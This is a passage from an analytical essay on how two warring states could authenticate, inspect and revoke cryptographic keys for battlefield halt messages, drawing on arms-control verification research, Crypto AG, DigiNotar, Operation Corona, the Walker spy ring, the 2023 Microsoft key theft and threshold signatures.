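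### Why neither side will accept the other's box

For an ordinary halt, A can build its own device to sign the message and B can build its own device to check it, as long as both follow the same message format. But A may also want assurance that B's weapons will stop. A treaty could require every automated gun and drone to contain a stop module, a small unit that blocks firing when it receives a valid halt.

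If A built the modules, B would fear that they contained a secret command that could disarm B's weapons at any time, or a hidden transmitter that revealed the weapons' locations. If B built the modules, A would fear that they would accept every halt message in peacetime tests but reject every one in war.

Testing cannot settle either worry. Kouzes and Fuller call such a feature a hidden switch in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001), and note that ordinary tests of a device will not necessarily reveal it. The switch might respond to only one 64-bit number, and trying every such number at a rate of a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

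Buying from a neutral supplier does not guarantee that equipment is secure, as the Crypto AG affair showed. This Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. Switzerland's neutrality helped attract customers who would not have bought such machines from a great power. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had many of its machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

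Questioning Crypto AG's staff would not have helped, because most of them did not know who owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he had no secret to reveal. The company's weakened machines exposed the contents of messages, whereas a halt message mainly needs protection against forgery. But a maker that can weaken a cipher can also make a signing device leak its key, which would allow forgery. The hotline's Norwegian machines carried less of this risk, because each government made the key tapes for its own messages.

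### Choosing equipment at random

Arms-control engineers have worked for decades on equipment that two states can share even though they distrust each other. Their usual example is a detector that measures a nuclear warhead on its owner's territory. The host certifies the detector by checking that it reveals no secrets about the warhead's design, and the monitor authenticates it by checking that its readings are true. Authentication in this field therefore covers the equipment as well as the data it produces (Tolk, 2015, *Authentication in Arms Control*).

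Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, since whoever has it last could alter it. Neither wants the other to build it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way round this. Applied to the stop modules, with B as host and A as monitor, it would work like this:

1. A and B design the module together and document every part, so that neither can include a component the other does not understand.
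2. B examines a batch of finished modules in private and certifies them all.
3. A picks one at random for B's weapon and others to take home. The two sides store the rest under joint seal as spares.
4. A takes its modules apart, compares them with the design and runs any tests it likes.
5. The two sides test the chosen module together.
6. B installs it.

B never has to use a module that A has handled in private. A cannot open the module in use, but B did not know which module A would choose, so B could not have rigged only that one.

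Suppose there are ten modules, and A picks one for use and three to take apart. If A always recognizes a rigged module when it opens one, B's chances are as follows:

| Modules that B rigs | A finds a rigged one | A rigged one goes into use and A finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

B's best strategy is to rig two modules, but B is still four times as likely to get caught as to succeed. Sampling works less well against a few rigged modules in a large fleet. If B makes 5,100 modules and A takes 100 apart, A will almost certainly find a rigged one when B has rigged one in 20, but A's chance is only about 18% when B has rigged ten in total.

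These odds also hold only if nobody swaps a module after A has chosen it. Kouzes and Fuller recommend tamper-evident seals watched by cameras, because a cheat then has to defeat both at once. That is feasible at a storage site, but in a war A's inspectors cannot watch 5,000 weapons at the front, and B's mechanics will have to open some of them for repairs.

MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that engineers had only partly tried out joint development. They also assume that both states are committed to the agreement and do not consider what happens if one is not. Two enemies could sign a treaty in good faith and abandon that commitment once fighting starts.

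Secret keys also complicate joint inspection. In slides for the same talk, MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the conditions for equipment that both sides can inspect. A stop module can meet this condition because it needs only verifying keys. A's signing device needs a secret key, so the two sides would have to finish choosing and inspecting such devices before A loaded its key into one.

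### Open designs that each state builds itself

A and B could instead publish a common design and each manufacture its own equipment, as CATALINK's developers suggest for their devices. Neither side would then need seals, inspectors or access to the other's weapons. But A would learn nothing about what B had built and could only watch whether B's guns stopped. Random selection is therefore justified only if A needs assurance about a device inside B's forces.

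Publishing a chip's design also does not prove that the chip matches it. Few countries can manufacture advanced chips, so most states would have to buy them from foreign factories. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a radiation detector built around the 6502, a processor from 1975. The 6502's makers could hardly have planned a hidden switch for a use that nobody had yet imagined. The chip also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough to check against the design under a microscope. Kouzes and Fuller also suggest that an older, simpler processor may be preferable to a powerful one with many unnecessary features.

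Old hardware limits the choice of cryptography. A 6502 processor would probably take minutes to check an elliptic-curve signature, but it could hash a prearranged halt number in under a second. It would therefore suit a module that carries out only a few fixed halts.

The software needs the same scrutiny. Kouzes and Fuller advise inspectors to rebuild each program from its source code and compare the result with what the device runs. If a device uses mass-market software, they suggest buying another copy anonymously and comparing the two. Even a program that matches may be unsafe, because the American computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a rigged compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source.

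Two separately built devices may also interpret the same message differently. A and B can reduce this risk by exchanging test messages in peacetime, including faulty ones that both devices should reject.

### Hardware that protects keys

A's signing device and B's gateway both hold secret keys, which a tamper-responding module can protect from being copied by a thief. The maker wraps the module's circuits in a fine mesh of wires and seals them in resin. Drilling through the mesh breaks a wire, which makes the module erase its key. The module also has sensors for cold and radiation, because either can preserve the contents of a memory chip that should have gone blank.

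IBM's 4758, which banks used from the late 1990s, was a well-known module of this kind. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from one without opening it, by sending its banking software a series of commands that were each permitted but together revealed the keys. They needed about 20 minutes with the module and two days of computing on a circuit board that cost $995. The mesh also doesn't stop an officer who is entitled to use the key.

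The protection can also cause missed halts. If a nearby explosion or a flat battery makes A's module erase its key, A can't sign a halt until it brings in a spare. States can also spend far more on an attack than a bank robber can. *Toward Trusted Sensors for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, Philippe and colleagues, 2017) concludes that ordinary electronic security, which relies on stored digital secrets, is vulnerable when such states distrust each other.

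A device with a physically unclonable function can derive its key from tiny irregularities in a chip instead of storing it. In one common type of memory, each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on minute differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern is nearly the same each time a given chip is switched on, but it differs from chip to chip. *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control* (Forden, 2019) proposes that nuclear weapons regenerate their private keys from such a pattern whenever they need them. A thief who searched the memory of a switched-off weapon would find no key.

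The key must be exactly the same at every start, because a single wrong bit makes it useless. If each cell comes up wrong 5% of the time, a 256-bit key taken from 256 cells will be correct only about twice in a million starts. If the device instead takes each bit from the majority of 15 cells, the key will be wrong only about once in 21,000 starts. But if age or cold raises the cells' error rate to 15%, the key will be wrong about one start in seven. Forden says research is still needed on whether the pattern stays stable over a nuclear weapon's lifetime.

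These chips are also less secure than their name suggests. Someone who can query one without limit may learn enough to build a device that gives the same responses, so Forden would cap the number of queries. In 2013 researchers in Berlin made a physical copy of one by altering a second chip with an ion beam. Someone who captures a working device may not need to copy it, because it will regenerate its key for anyone who can switch it on and get past its other defences.

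A chip-derived key would be of limited use for direct recognition, because B's drones check halts with A's verifying key, which needs protection against replacement, not theft. A drone could use its chip-derived key to compute a tag for its stored copy of A's key and check that tag each time it starts. It could also use a chip-derived key to sign its acknowledgement.

Forden's second use for these chips may be more helpful to A. The two states would manufacture the chips together and record each one's responses to a long list of inputs. They would keep this record in a sealed store that opens only when both are present. An inspector could then send a few of the inputs to a stop module in one of B's guns and confirm that it was the module A had chosen. The chip would break after a fixed number of inputs, so B could not collect enough responses to build a copy.

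## Revoking and replacing keys during a crisis

The keys that A gives B in peacetime will work in a crisis only while nobody else can use them. If a thief copies A's signing key after the fighting starts, A has to withdraw it and get B to accept another. By then, the thief may control the line and the embassies may have closed.

### Expiry, replacement, revocation and recovery

Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guide for NIST, deal separately with how long a key lasts, how to change it, how to revoke it and how to recover from a theft. For A's key A-17, the differences are:

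| | When it happens | What B needs from A |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A-17 reaches its end date, 31 May | Nothing |
| Routine replacement | A-18 takes over on a planned day | A-18, endorsed by a key that B still trusts |
| Revocation | A learns or suspects that somebody has stolen A-17 | A notice to stop accepting A-17 |
| Recovery | A no longer has a working key that B trusts | A new key, and a reason to trust it that does not depend on A-17 |

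When the communication link is down, expiry is the only way to retire a key. Recovering from a stolen key is the hardest task, because a thief who has A's key A-17 can sign anything that A could sign with it.

### The thief can report the theft too

A theft seems to leave B without a good choice:

1. A must tell B at once, because the thief can forge a halt at any moment.
2. The thief can send B the same notice, signed with the same key.
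3. If B believes every such notice, anyone who has the key can cut the line between the two states.
4. If B waits for proof, the thief can go on forging halts until the proof arrives.

However, if the notice carries a valid A-17 signature, B should stop accepting A-17 immediately, whoever sent it. Either A sent the notice and wants the key withdrawn, or a thief sent it and the key has been stolen. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) sets the same rule for the keys that protect the internet's directory of names. Only someone who holds a key can revoke it, and the revocation takes effect immediately and permanently. B should give an unsigned warning less weight because anyone can send one.

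Someone who has stolen A's key can still cut off authenticated messages from A to B by revoking it. A thief who plans to forge a halt has no reason to do this, since the key would become useless, but a third state that wants the war to continue might. If A has a reserve key that the thief lacks, B can switch to it after a short break in communication, so the damage is serious only if A has no such key.

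B must not let the holder of A-17 choose the replacement, though, because a thief could write "A-17 is stolen, use this key instead" and take permanent control of the line. StJohns therefore treats new keys much more cautiously than revocations. A receiver waits at least 30 days before trusting a new key, which gives the owner time to revoke the key that introduced it. Two states at war can't wait that long, so they have to agree on the reserve keys beforehand.

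Short-lived keys make it less urgent for A to tell B that a key has been stolen, because the key soon expires even if A never learns of the theft. They also help when a revocation notice cannot get through. StJohns concedes that a thief who controls the line can hide a revocation from a receiver by replacing the owner's data with data signed only by the stolen key.

### Preparing the next key

A can make a separate revocation key that does nothing except withdraw A-17, and keep it offline in another building. In the simplest version, the revocation key is a secret number, like the one in the one-bit halt, and A revokes A-17 by revealing it. A replay does no harm because the revocation is permanent. A can revoke the key this way even if the thief has destroyed the signing device. It can also leave copies of the number with its mission at the United Nations or with a neutral state. Anyone holding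 a copy could stop messages signed with A-17 from being accepted, but could not use the number to forge a halt.

A could also keep a key offline that overrules its everyday one. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) describes such a system for social media accounts, each of which has up to five ranked keys. For 72 hours, the holder of a higher-ranked key can undo any change made with a lower-ranked one, including closing the account. A could use this to reverse a thief's replacement of its key. But this would not undo the harm if a false halt had already exposed B's troops, and in a three-day crisis B could not treat any change of key as final until the crisis was nearly over.

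A better way to replace a key quickly is for A to choose its successor in advance and give B only the hash. Housley (2019), in *Hash Of Root Key Certificate Extension*, sets out the method for root keys. With A's keys, it would work like this:

1. A makes two key pairs, A-17 and A-18, and hashes A-18's verifying key.
2. A gives B the verifying key of A-17 together with that hash, and locks A-18 away.
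3. To replace A-17, A makes a third pair, A-19. It sends B the verifying key of A-18 and the hash of A-19's, both signed with A-18.
4. B hashes the key it has received. If the result matches the hash it already holds and the signature is valid, B accepts A-18. Otherwise it ignores the message.

A thief who has only A-17 cannot choose the next key, because B relies on the hash it received in peacetime. But a thief who steals A-18 before A has used it can switch B to that key and commit B to a successor of the thief's choosing. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KID0005*, which describes a similar scheme, warns that such a takeover may be irreversible. A should therefore keep A-18 well away from A-17.

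A can also lose the reserve key. Housley points out that if the device holding it fails, the owner remains committed to a key it no longer has and must deliver a new one from scratch. A backup prevents this but gives thieves a second target. The same problem arises if somebody breaks the mathematics behind A-18, so A could commit to two alternative successors that use different mathematics. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest combining hash functions so that each state has to trust only the one it proposed. Website owners may soon use similar commitments, as a draft from the IETF (2026) would let them publish the hash of the quantum-resistant key they intend to use next.

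Shared keys need a different method, because A cannot reveal a new secret over an open line. Both states can store matching sets of keys, numbered and sealed, much as the two ends of the hotline held matching tapes. Suppose they exchange ten sets in peacetime and a thief copies set 3. A opens set 4 and sends "change to set 4" with a tag made from a key in that set. B opens its own set 4, checks the tag, and destroys set 3 if the tag is right. B should advance only one set at a time, since a thief who had stolen set 9 could otherwise trick B into discarding sets 4 through 8. The main weakness is that a burglar who photographs every set in either state's safe can use them all.

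A could also use its root key to endorse a new signing key for each day. A can sign 90 daily endorsements in one sitting and send them to B in peacetime, which takes about 10 kilobytes. A keeps each signing key sealed until its day. B would then stop accepting a stolen key within a day, unless an attacker set B's clock back.

A can require a quorum for replacements. B might accept an unplanned new key only if three of five named officials in A have signed it, but let any one of the five revoke a key. That makes false replacements difficult without slowing genuine revocations. But it could leave A without a key if bombing had scattered the officials.

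### A theft in a 72-hour crisis

Suppose that B holds A-17's verifying key, the hash of A-18's verifying key and the hash of A-17's revocation number. The crisis then unfolds as follows:

- Hour 0: Fighting starts. Both embassies close within hours.
- Hour 10: An agent of a third country copies A-17. Nobody notices.
- Hour 14: The thief sends B a halt for sector 4, numbered 119, and jams A's receivers so that A misses the acknowledgement. B's guns stop for 20 minutes, and a militia that the third country supports attacks through the sector.
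- Hour 20: A sends a halt of its own, also numbered 119. B refuses it because it has already accepted that number, and its signed reply includes the hash of the earlier message. A never sent that message, so somebody else must have its key.
- Hour 21: After an hour of jamming, A gets the revocation number through by another route. B stops accepting A-17.
- Hour 23: The thief sends B a new key signed with A-17. B rejects it because A-17 is no longer valid and the new key does not match the hash.
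- Hour 26: An officer brings A-18 from a second site. A sends its verifying key, the hash of A-19, the hash of a new revocation number and a signature. The 160 bytes take 17 seconds to send, and B accepts the key.
- Hour 27: A requests a two-minute halt with A-18. B's radar shows that A's guns have stopped, and the two sides agree on 20 minutes. A-19 remains in reserve for the other 45 hours.

With other preparations, the same theft would have gone differently:

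| What the two states prepared | When the thief can forge halts | When A has no key that B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Only A-17, and B waits for proof of theft | Hours 10 to 72 | Never, but B cannot tell A's halts from the thief's |
| Only A-17, and B believes a signed notice | Hours 10 to 21 | Hours 21 to 72 |
| Revocation number and committed successor | Hours 10 to 21 | Hours 21 to 26 |
| Sealed key sets at both headquarters | Hours 10 to 21 | Never, unless the thief copied the next set too |
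| Daily keys that change at hour 24 | Hours 10 to 24 | Never |

In the example, the thief could forge halts for 11 hours, and A did not know about the theft for ten of them, so a faster notice could have shortened that period by at most an hour. If A had changed its key every six hours, A-17 would have expired at hour 12, two hours before the thief used it. But a thief with lasting access to A's headquarters could have stolen the next key as well.

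### Why A might keep quiet

In the example, A revoked its key as soon as it knew about the theft. A real government might hesitate to tell its enemy during a war that its headquarters is insecure. It might also have to protect the source of its information. If A has a spy in the third country's government, revoking A-17 an hour after the theft would give the thief reason to look for one. A may prefer to leave the key valid and watch what the thief does, although B's troops bear the risk.

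B may also have a reason to stay silent. If its spies obtained a copy of key A-17, B could forge halt messages from A and show them to neutral governments.

The two states can change keys often, at irregular intervals and without giving reasons, so that A can replace a stolen key without revealing the theft. However, B then does not learn which earlier halts to doubt. The states can also agree that A answers for every halt signed with A-17 until it revokes the key. This rule gives A a reason to report a theft promptly, and makes it harder for A to disown a halt by inventing a theft afterwards. Trust over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, a specification for managing keys, likewise holds owners responsible for what others sign with their stolen keys.

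DigiNotar, the Dutch company whose false Google certificate exposed users in Iran, kept its break-in quiet for 40 days after finding it. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, give these dates for 2011:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder enters the outer part of DigiNotar's network |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | A routine check finds false certificates, and DigiNotar revokes those it knows about |
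| 28 July | DigiNotar discovers that a computer in Iran has checked a false certificate |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the false Google certificate |
| 5 September | DigiNotar reports the break-in to the police |
| 20 September | A court declares the company bankrupt |

DigiNotar publicly acknowledged the false certificates only after the attacks on Google users, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. It had hired a security firm in July and believed it had contained the break-in. But it could not revoke certificates it did not know about. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the records.

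On 1 September DigiNotar therefore changed its system for answering validity checks. The system had in effect approved every certificate that DigiNotar had not revoked, but now it rejected any certificate missing from DigiNotar's records. This was still not entirely safe, since the intruder might have made false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones.

The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, but so many services relied on the company that full revocation took much longer. DigiNotar's certificates for government services lasted until 28 September, and many others until 1 November. The tax administration kept some after that, with extra precautions.

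### Why websites are moving to shorter-lived keys

A browser can check with the company that issued a certificate whether it is still valid. If no reply came, most browsers traditionally accepted the certificate anyway, because a fault at one company could otherwise have blocked thousands of websites. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, since an attacker who controls the connection can block the request and have a revoked certificate accepted.

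Partly for this reason, the industry is relying more on expiry. In April 2025 certificate companies and browser makers voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to shorten the lifetime of website certificates (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The proposal argued that checks for revoked certificates often ran slowly or failed, and that companies did not always revoke certificates on time. Browsers, by contrast, enforce expiry dates reliably.

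The maximum certificate lifetime had been 398 days. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, already offers one that lasts six days, though most of its certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

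This suggests that two enemy states should prefer expiry over revocation, and list the keys they accept instead of those they reject. The Google certificate came to light because the Chrome browser checked more than whether a recognized company had signed Google's certificates, and so showed the Gmail user a warning. Similarly, B should store A's exact keys rather than accept any key that a third party vouches for.

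Revoking keys on the web is hard mainly because there are so many of them, but A and B may have only a dozen between them. B can check every key on its list each morning, and an officer can telephone about any doubtful one.

In other ways the states are worse off than websites. A website that loses its key can usually get a new certificate within minutes by proving that it controls its address, but A has no similar way to prove itself to B. Browser makers can also use a software update to stop trusting a failed certificate company, but no one has that authority over two enemies. Very short key lifetimes are also riskier in a war. If fighting cuts the line for a week, a six-day key may expire before A can deliver the next one, so B should hold several future keys or their hashes in advance.

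### What B should do while a key is in doubt

A signed revocation is conclusive, but B will often have weaker evidence that a key is compromised. An anonymous caller may say that somebody has stolen A-17, B's spies may hear a rumour, or two different halts may arrive with the same number. NIST's guidance allows a key in such cases to be "suspended" without being classed as compromised, according to Keyfactor's *NIST Standards for Private Key Management*.

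The argument for accepting halt messages in the meantime is that most rumours of a stolen key may be false. If B rejected halt messages after every rumour, a third state could keep the war going with a few anonymous calls, without stealing a key. A may also be trying to end an accidental clash at that moment, and a 20-minute pause in one sector may do B little harm.

B has reason to refuse because the thief chooses when to send a false halt and will probably do so just before an attack. B may also have already lost troops to a false halt. Trust over IP advises withholding trust from a key's owner when signed records conflict, until the owner resolves the conflict. It also warns that a thief and a dishonest owner can look the same. Withholding trust works well for records that can wait, but B may miss a real halt if it waits.

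The right choice depends on how likely the message is to be genuine and how much harm each mistake would do. If obeying a forged halt would harm B four times as much as ignoring a genuine one, B should accept a halt only if it is more than 80% sure the message is genuine. Sending a challenge would not make B more certain, because a thief who has the key can sign the answer.

B can better judge whether a halt message is genuine by asking A to stop firing first. A thief in a third country can sign a message with A-17 but usually cannot stop A's guns. B could reply that it will stop once those guns have been quiet for two minutes. If A never sent the halt, this reply may also alert it to the theft. A would be exposed for those two minutes, which seems reasonable when its own key is in doubt. But the thief might wait for a natural lull, or might be an officer who commands the guns. B should therefore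 accept only short halts in one sector and keep its air defence active.

Unlike an officer at B's gateway, a drone cannot weigh such evidence, so B should tell any drones that check A's messages themselves to stop accepting A-17 at the first serious doubt. A drone that has lost contact will miss that instruction, which is another reason to give each drone only a day's permission at a time.

The suspension also needs a time limit, or B could leave A without a working key indefinitely. A can usually end the doubt by switching to A-18, whether or not the theft was real. If A has not switched within, say, six hours of B's request, B could revoke A-17 on its own.

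A revocation may also arrive eight minutes into a 20-minute halt. If the halt was genuine, A's forces are still holding their fire, and B would be attacking them during a pause A requested if it resumed firing. If the halt was false, each further minute helps the attacker. The revocation should therefore block new halts without automatically ending the current one. B can check whether A has stopped firing, and give the agreed two minutes' notice if it wants to end the halt early. If A's forces are already firing or advancing, B has no reason to wait.

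## Stolen keys, insiders and deceitful halts

State A can revoke a stolen key only after somebody notices the theft. Until then, State B cannot tell a false halt for sector 4 from a genuine one. The sender might be an outsider who stole A's signing key, or an officer in A who used a real key without permission. A's government might also have sent the halt itself, planning to attack while B holds its fire.

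| Who deceives B | Would it help if several officers had to sign? | Would it help if B limited every halt? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a stolen key | Yes | Yes |
| A disloyal officer in A | Yes, unless enough colleagues join in | Yes |
| A's government | No | Yes |

### Voices on the night fighters' frequency

In October 1943 the Royal Air Force began giving orders to German night fighters without stealing any key. German ground controllers guided the fighters to British bombers by voice radio. In Operation Corona, German speakers in Britain, many of them Jewish refugees, imitated those controllers. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* explains that the British signals were strong enough for pilots to mistake the voices for their own controllers. According to SMU's *Operation Corona*, the speakers told pilots to land immediately, in effect a false halt, sent them to another area or gave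 them misleading courses.

The RAF first used Corona on the night of 22 October, during a raid on Kassel. In an often-repeated story about that night, a German controller began to swear. The British speaker told the pilots that the Englishman was now swearing, and the controller shouted that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman. Secret WW2's *Operation Corona* reports that the Luftwaffe replaced its male controllers with women, and that the RAF then put German-speaking women on the air. An impostor listening in could copy anything a controller said to prove his identity.

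Corona's effect is hard to judge, since the RAF still lost 43 of the 569 bombers it sent to Kassel. But it worked at all only because the pilots couldn't check orders cryptographically. An authentication tag would have exposed the false orders, though the Luftwaffe had no practical way to attach one to speech.

### The checks that London ignored

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent British-trained agents into occupied Europe, had its radio operators put agreed mistakes into every message as a check. If the mistakes were missing, London was supposed to conclude that the Germans had captured the operator.

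In March 1942 the Germans captured Hubert Lauwers, an SOE operator in the Netherlands, and forced him to transmit. He left out his true security check and trusted London to notice. London instead told him to receive another agent, whom the Germans captured on arrival on 27 March. According to The Independent, London also radioed one operator to use his security checks, which told the Germans that such checks existed.

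The Germans called the operation Englandspiel, the England game, and captured more than 50 agents through it. According to the blog heroespath, London dismissed the missing checks as ordinary errors, which were common because messages passed through several rounds of radio and enciphering. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch agents never made a coding mistake, but the drops continued.

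Two captured agents escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland with the truth. The Germans then used a captured radio to report that the two men were working for the Gestapo, and Britain locked them up when they arrived. In September 1944 the Germans killed 47 SOE and resistance prisoners at Mauthausen.

Here the check existed, but people didn't pay attention to it. If B's equipment rejects every halt without a valid signature, a tired officer can't accept one. B also shouldn't let messages sent with a suspect key discredit a warning from another source. London made that mistake with the two escaped agents.

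### Keys for sale

In the 1970s the Soviet Union was buying the keys to American cipher machines, though the machines themselves were sound. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* reports that John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviets from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. His friend Jerry Whitworth, also a Navy communications specialist, was the other main member of Walker's spy ring.

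On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized the American intelligence ship USS Pueblo. NSA's damage assessment (1969) listed two KW-7 teletype cipher machines and key lists for January to March among the items supposed to be aboard. The Navy could cancel captured key lists, but Walker and his friend could sell the replacements too. In a comment on Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), a veteran who served on Guam remembered messages replacing key cards after the seizure.

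According to Crypto Museum, North Korea probably passed the KW-7 to the Soviets, and the ring's keys and the knowledge from the ship let the Soviets decrypt well over a million messages. Walker had already been selling keys for more than five years when Boak taught new NSA staff in 1973 that a captured machine was useless without its keys. Rijmenants (2011) leaves open whether Walker's spying prompted the seizure of the ship.

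The Navy trusted Walker with the keys, so locking them in safes did not stop him. His spy ring lasted 17 years, until his former wife reported him to the FBI, according to Station HYPO. The veteran on Guam also recalled that the Navy's two-person rule for key material followed the Walker case.

Reading another navy's messages leaves no trace, so the Soviets could use the keys every day. But someone who steals A's halt key reveals the theft by using it. A patient thief would therefore save it for one important attack, so years without a false halt would not show B that the key was safe.

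### One stolen key and 22 organizations

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge access tokens, the signed passes that show a mail server that a user has already logged in. The servers accepted the tokens, and the hackers read e-mail from 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

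The mathematics of the signature was sound, but Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and failed to retire it in 2021 as planned. A US government review found that the company still did not know how the thieves had obtained it. A flaw in the checking software also led servers to accept the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, for government ones. A similar fault in B's equipment might let key A-17, which is valid only for sector 4, stop the whole front.

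ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* recounts that a customer, the US State Department, discovered the intrusion. The department noticed suspicious e-mail activity on 15 June 2023 because it kept a detailed log of who had opened its mailboxes and had written its own alert.

### State B depends on a safe it cannot inspect

People who guard a key badly usually suffer for it themselves, as the US Navy did with Walker. The State Department, however, relied on Microsoft to guard a key that its mail depended on. B is worse off still, because its enemy holds the key that can be used to stop B's guns from firing.

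A therefore has too little reason to guard the key well. Suppose a second guard post would cost A $1 million and prevent false halts that would cost B $10 million and A $0.5 million. The post would save the two states $9.5 million overall, but A would lose $0.5 million by building it. If B also signs halts for A, each state has leverage over the other, but neither can see whether the other is being careful.

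B cannot simply send inspectors to check how A protects the key, because they would learn the layout of A's vault and its guards' schedule. That information would help someone steal the key, and B is one of the parties most likely to try. An inspection would also show only how A kept the key that day.

B can ask A for precautions whose results it can see, such as short-lived keys or signatures from several keys. B can also protect itself without relying on A's honesty or care, by requiring its own signature on every halt that reaches its weapons or by setting limits in its own equipment.

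### Requiring several people to sign

A quorum rule requires several of A's officers to act together to issue a valid halt. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that any three of five officers can rebuild it, but any two learn nothing about it.

Two points determine a line, and three determine a parabola. Suppose A's key is the number 37. A picks two more numbers at random, here 20 and 5, and computes a share for each officer x:

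share = 37 + 20x + 5x² mod 101.

| Officer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 62 | 97 | 41 | 96 | 60 |

The key is the value of the parabola at x = 0. Officers 1, 2 and 3 can find it by computing 3 × 62 − 3 × 97 + 41 = −64 and adding 101 to get 37. If only the first two conspire, they can work out that the key is officer 3's share minus 4. But that share could be any number from 0 to 100, so the key could be too.

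Shamir's method has a weak moment, because some device has to put the whole key together in order to sign, and a thief who controls that device gets everything. Threshold signatures avoid this. In the small RSA example, A's signing key was 43 and its signature on message 12 was 23. A can instead give three officers the numbers 10, 14 and 19, which add up to 43. Each raises 12 to the power of their own number, divides by 85 and sends the remainder:

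| Officer's number | 10 | 14 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder sent | 9 | 49 | 28 |

Multiplying the three results gives 12,348, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 85. That is the same signature as before, and no device held the number 43 while signing. This version needs all three officers, but more elaborate schemes combine it with Shamir's idea so that any three of five officers can sign.

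B receives one ordinary signature, which takes no longer to send, but B can't tell whether three officers signed or one clerk with the whole key did. A could instead give B five separate verifying keys, and B's equipment could count the valid signatures. Sending three elliptic-curve signatures at 75 bits a second takes about 20 seconds, compared with seven for one. B would know that somebody had used three keys, but A might keep them all in the same place.

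### What a quorum gains and costs

Suppose that during a crisis each officer's key has a 2% chance of falling into the same thief's hands, and that each officer has a 20% chance of being out of reach when A wants to send a halt. If these events are independent, the thief gets exactly three of five keys with probability

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² = 0.0077%,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three officers out of five. Adding the chances of getting four or five keys brings the total to about 0.008%. A fails to send a halt if three or more officers are out of reach. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1%, and four or five bring it to 5.8%.

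| Officers who must sign | Chance that the thief can forge a halt | Chance that A cannot send one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 26% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Requiring three of five officers beats relying on a single officer on both counts, but it would still lose about one genuine halt in 17. Adding two more officers while still requiring three cuts that to about one in 200, and raises the chance of forgery only to one in 3,800. The first column gives the chance that a thief could forge halts at all during the crisis, while the second gives the chance of losing a genuine halt each time A needs one.

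### When one theft takes every key

The forgery figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that each key is exposed independently. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of a single event that exposes all five keys, such as a flaw in the signing devices or a disloyal technician who installed them all. The chance of forgery then rises from 0.008% to about 0.5%, which is 65 times as high. Requiring four or five signatures would hardly reduce it.

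Cryptocurrency thefts have shown how this happens. In March 2022 thieves took more than $500 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. The network required signatures from five of its nine keys. If each key had an independent 2% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least five would be less than one in two million. But one company controlled four of the keys and still had an old permission to sign with a fifth. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

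An attacker may not need to steal the keys if he can deceive the people who hold them. In February 2025 North Korean hackers altered a web page so that officials at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit saw a routine transfer on their screens. When the officials approved it, they signed away control of about $1.5 billion. Similarly, an altered screen could show three of A's officers "sector 4, 20 minutes" while their devices signed a halt for the whole front.

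Officers can also become unreachable at the same time. If there is a 10% chance that bombing or jamming cuts off all five, A's chance of failing to send a halt rises from 5.8% to about 15%. A may need a halt most in heavy fighting, when each officer may be out of reach more than half the time. A quorum of three in five would then be less reliable than a single officer with a single key.

A can reduce these shared risks by using devices from different makers, keeping them in different towns and having each officer read the halt on a separate screen. It should also choose officers who do not all owe their posts to the same general, since a faction planning a coup might otherwise control a quorum. B cannot check whether A has done any of this.

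### Officers who sign under threat

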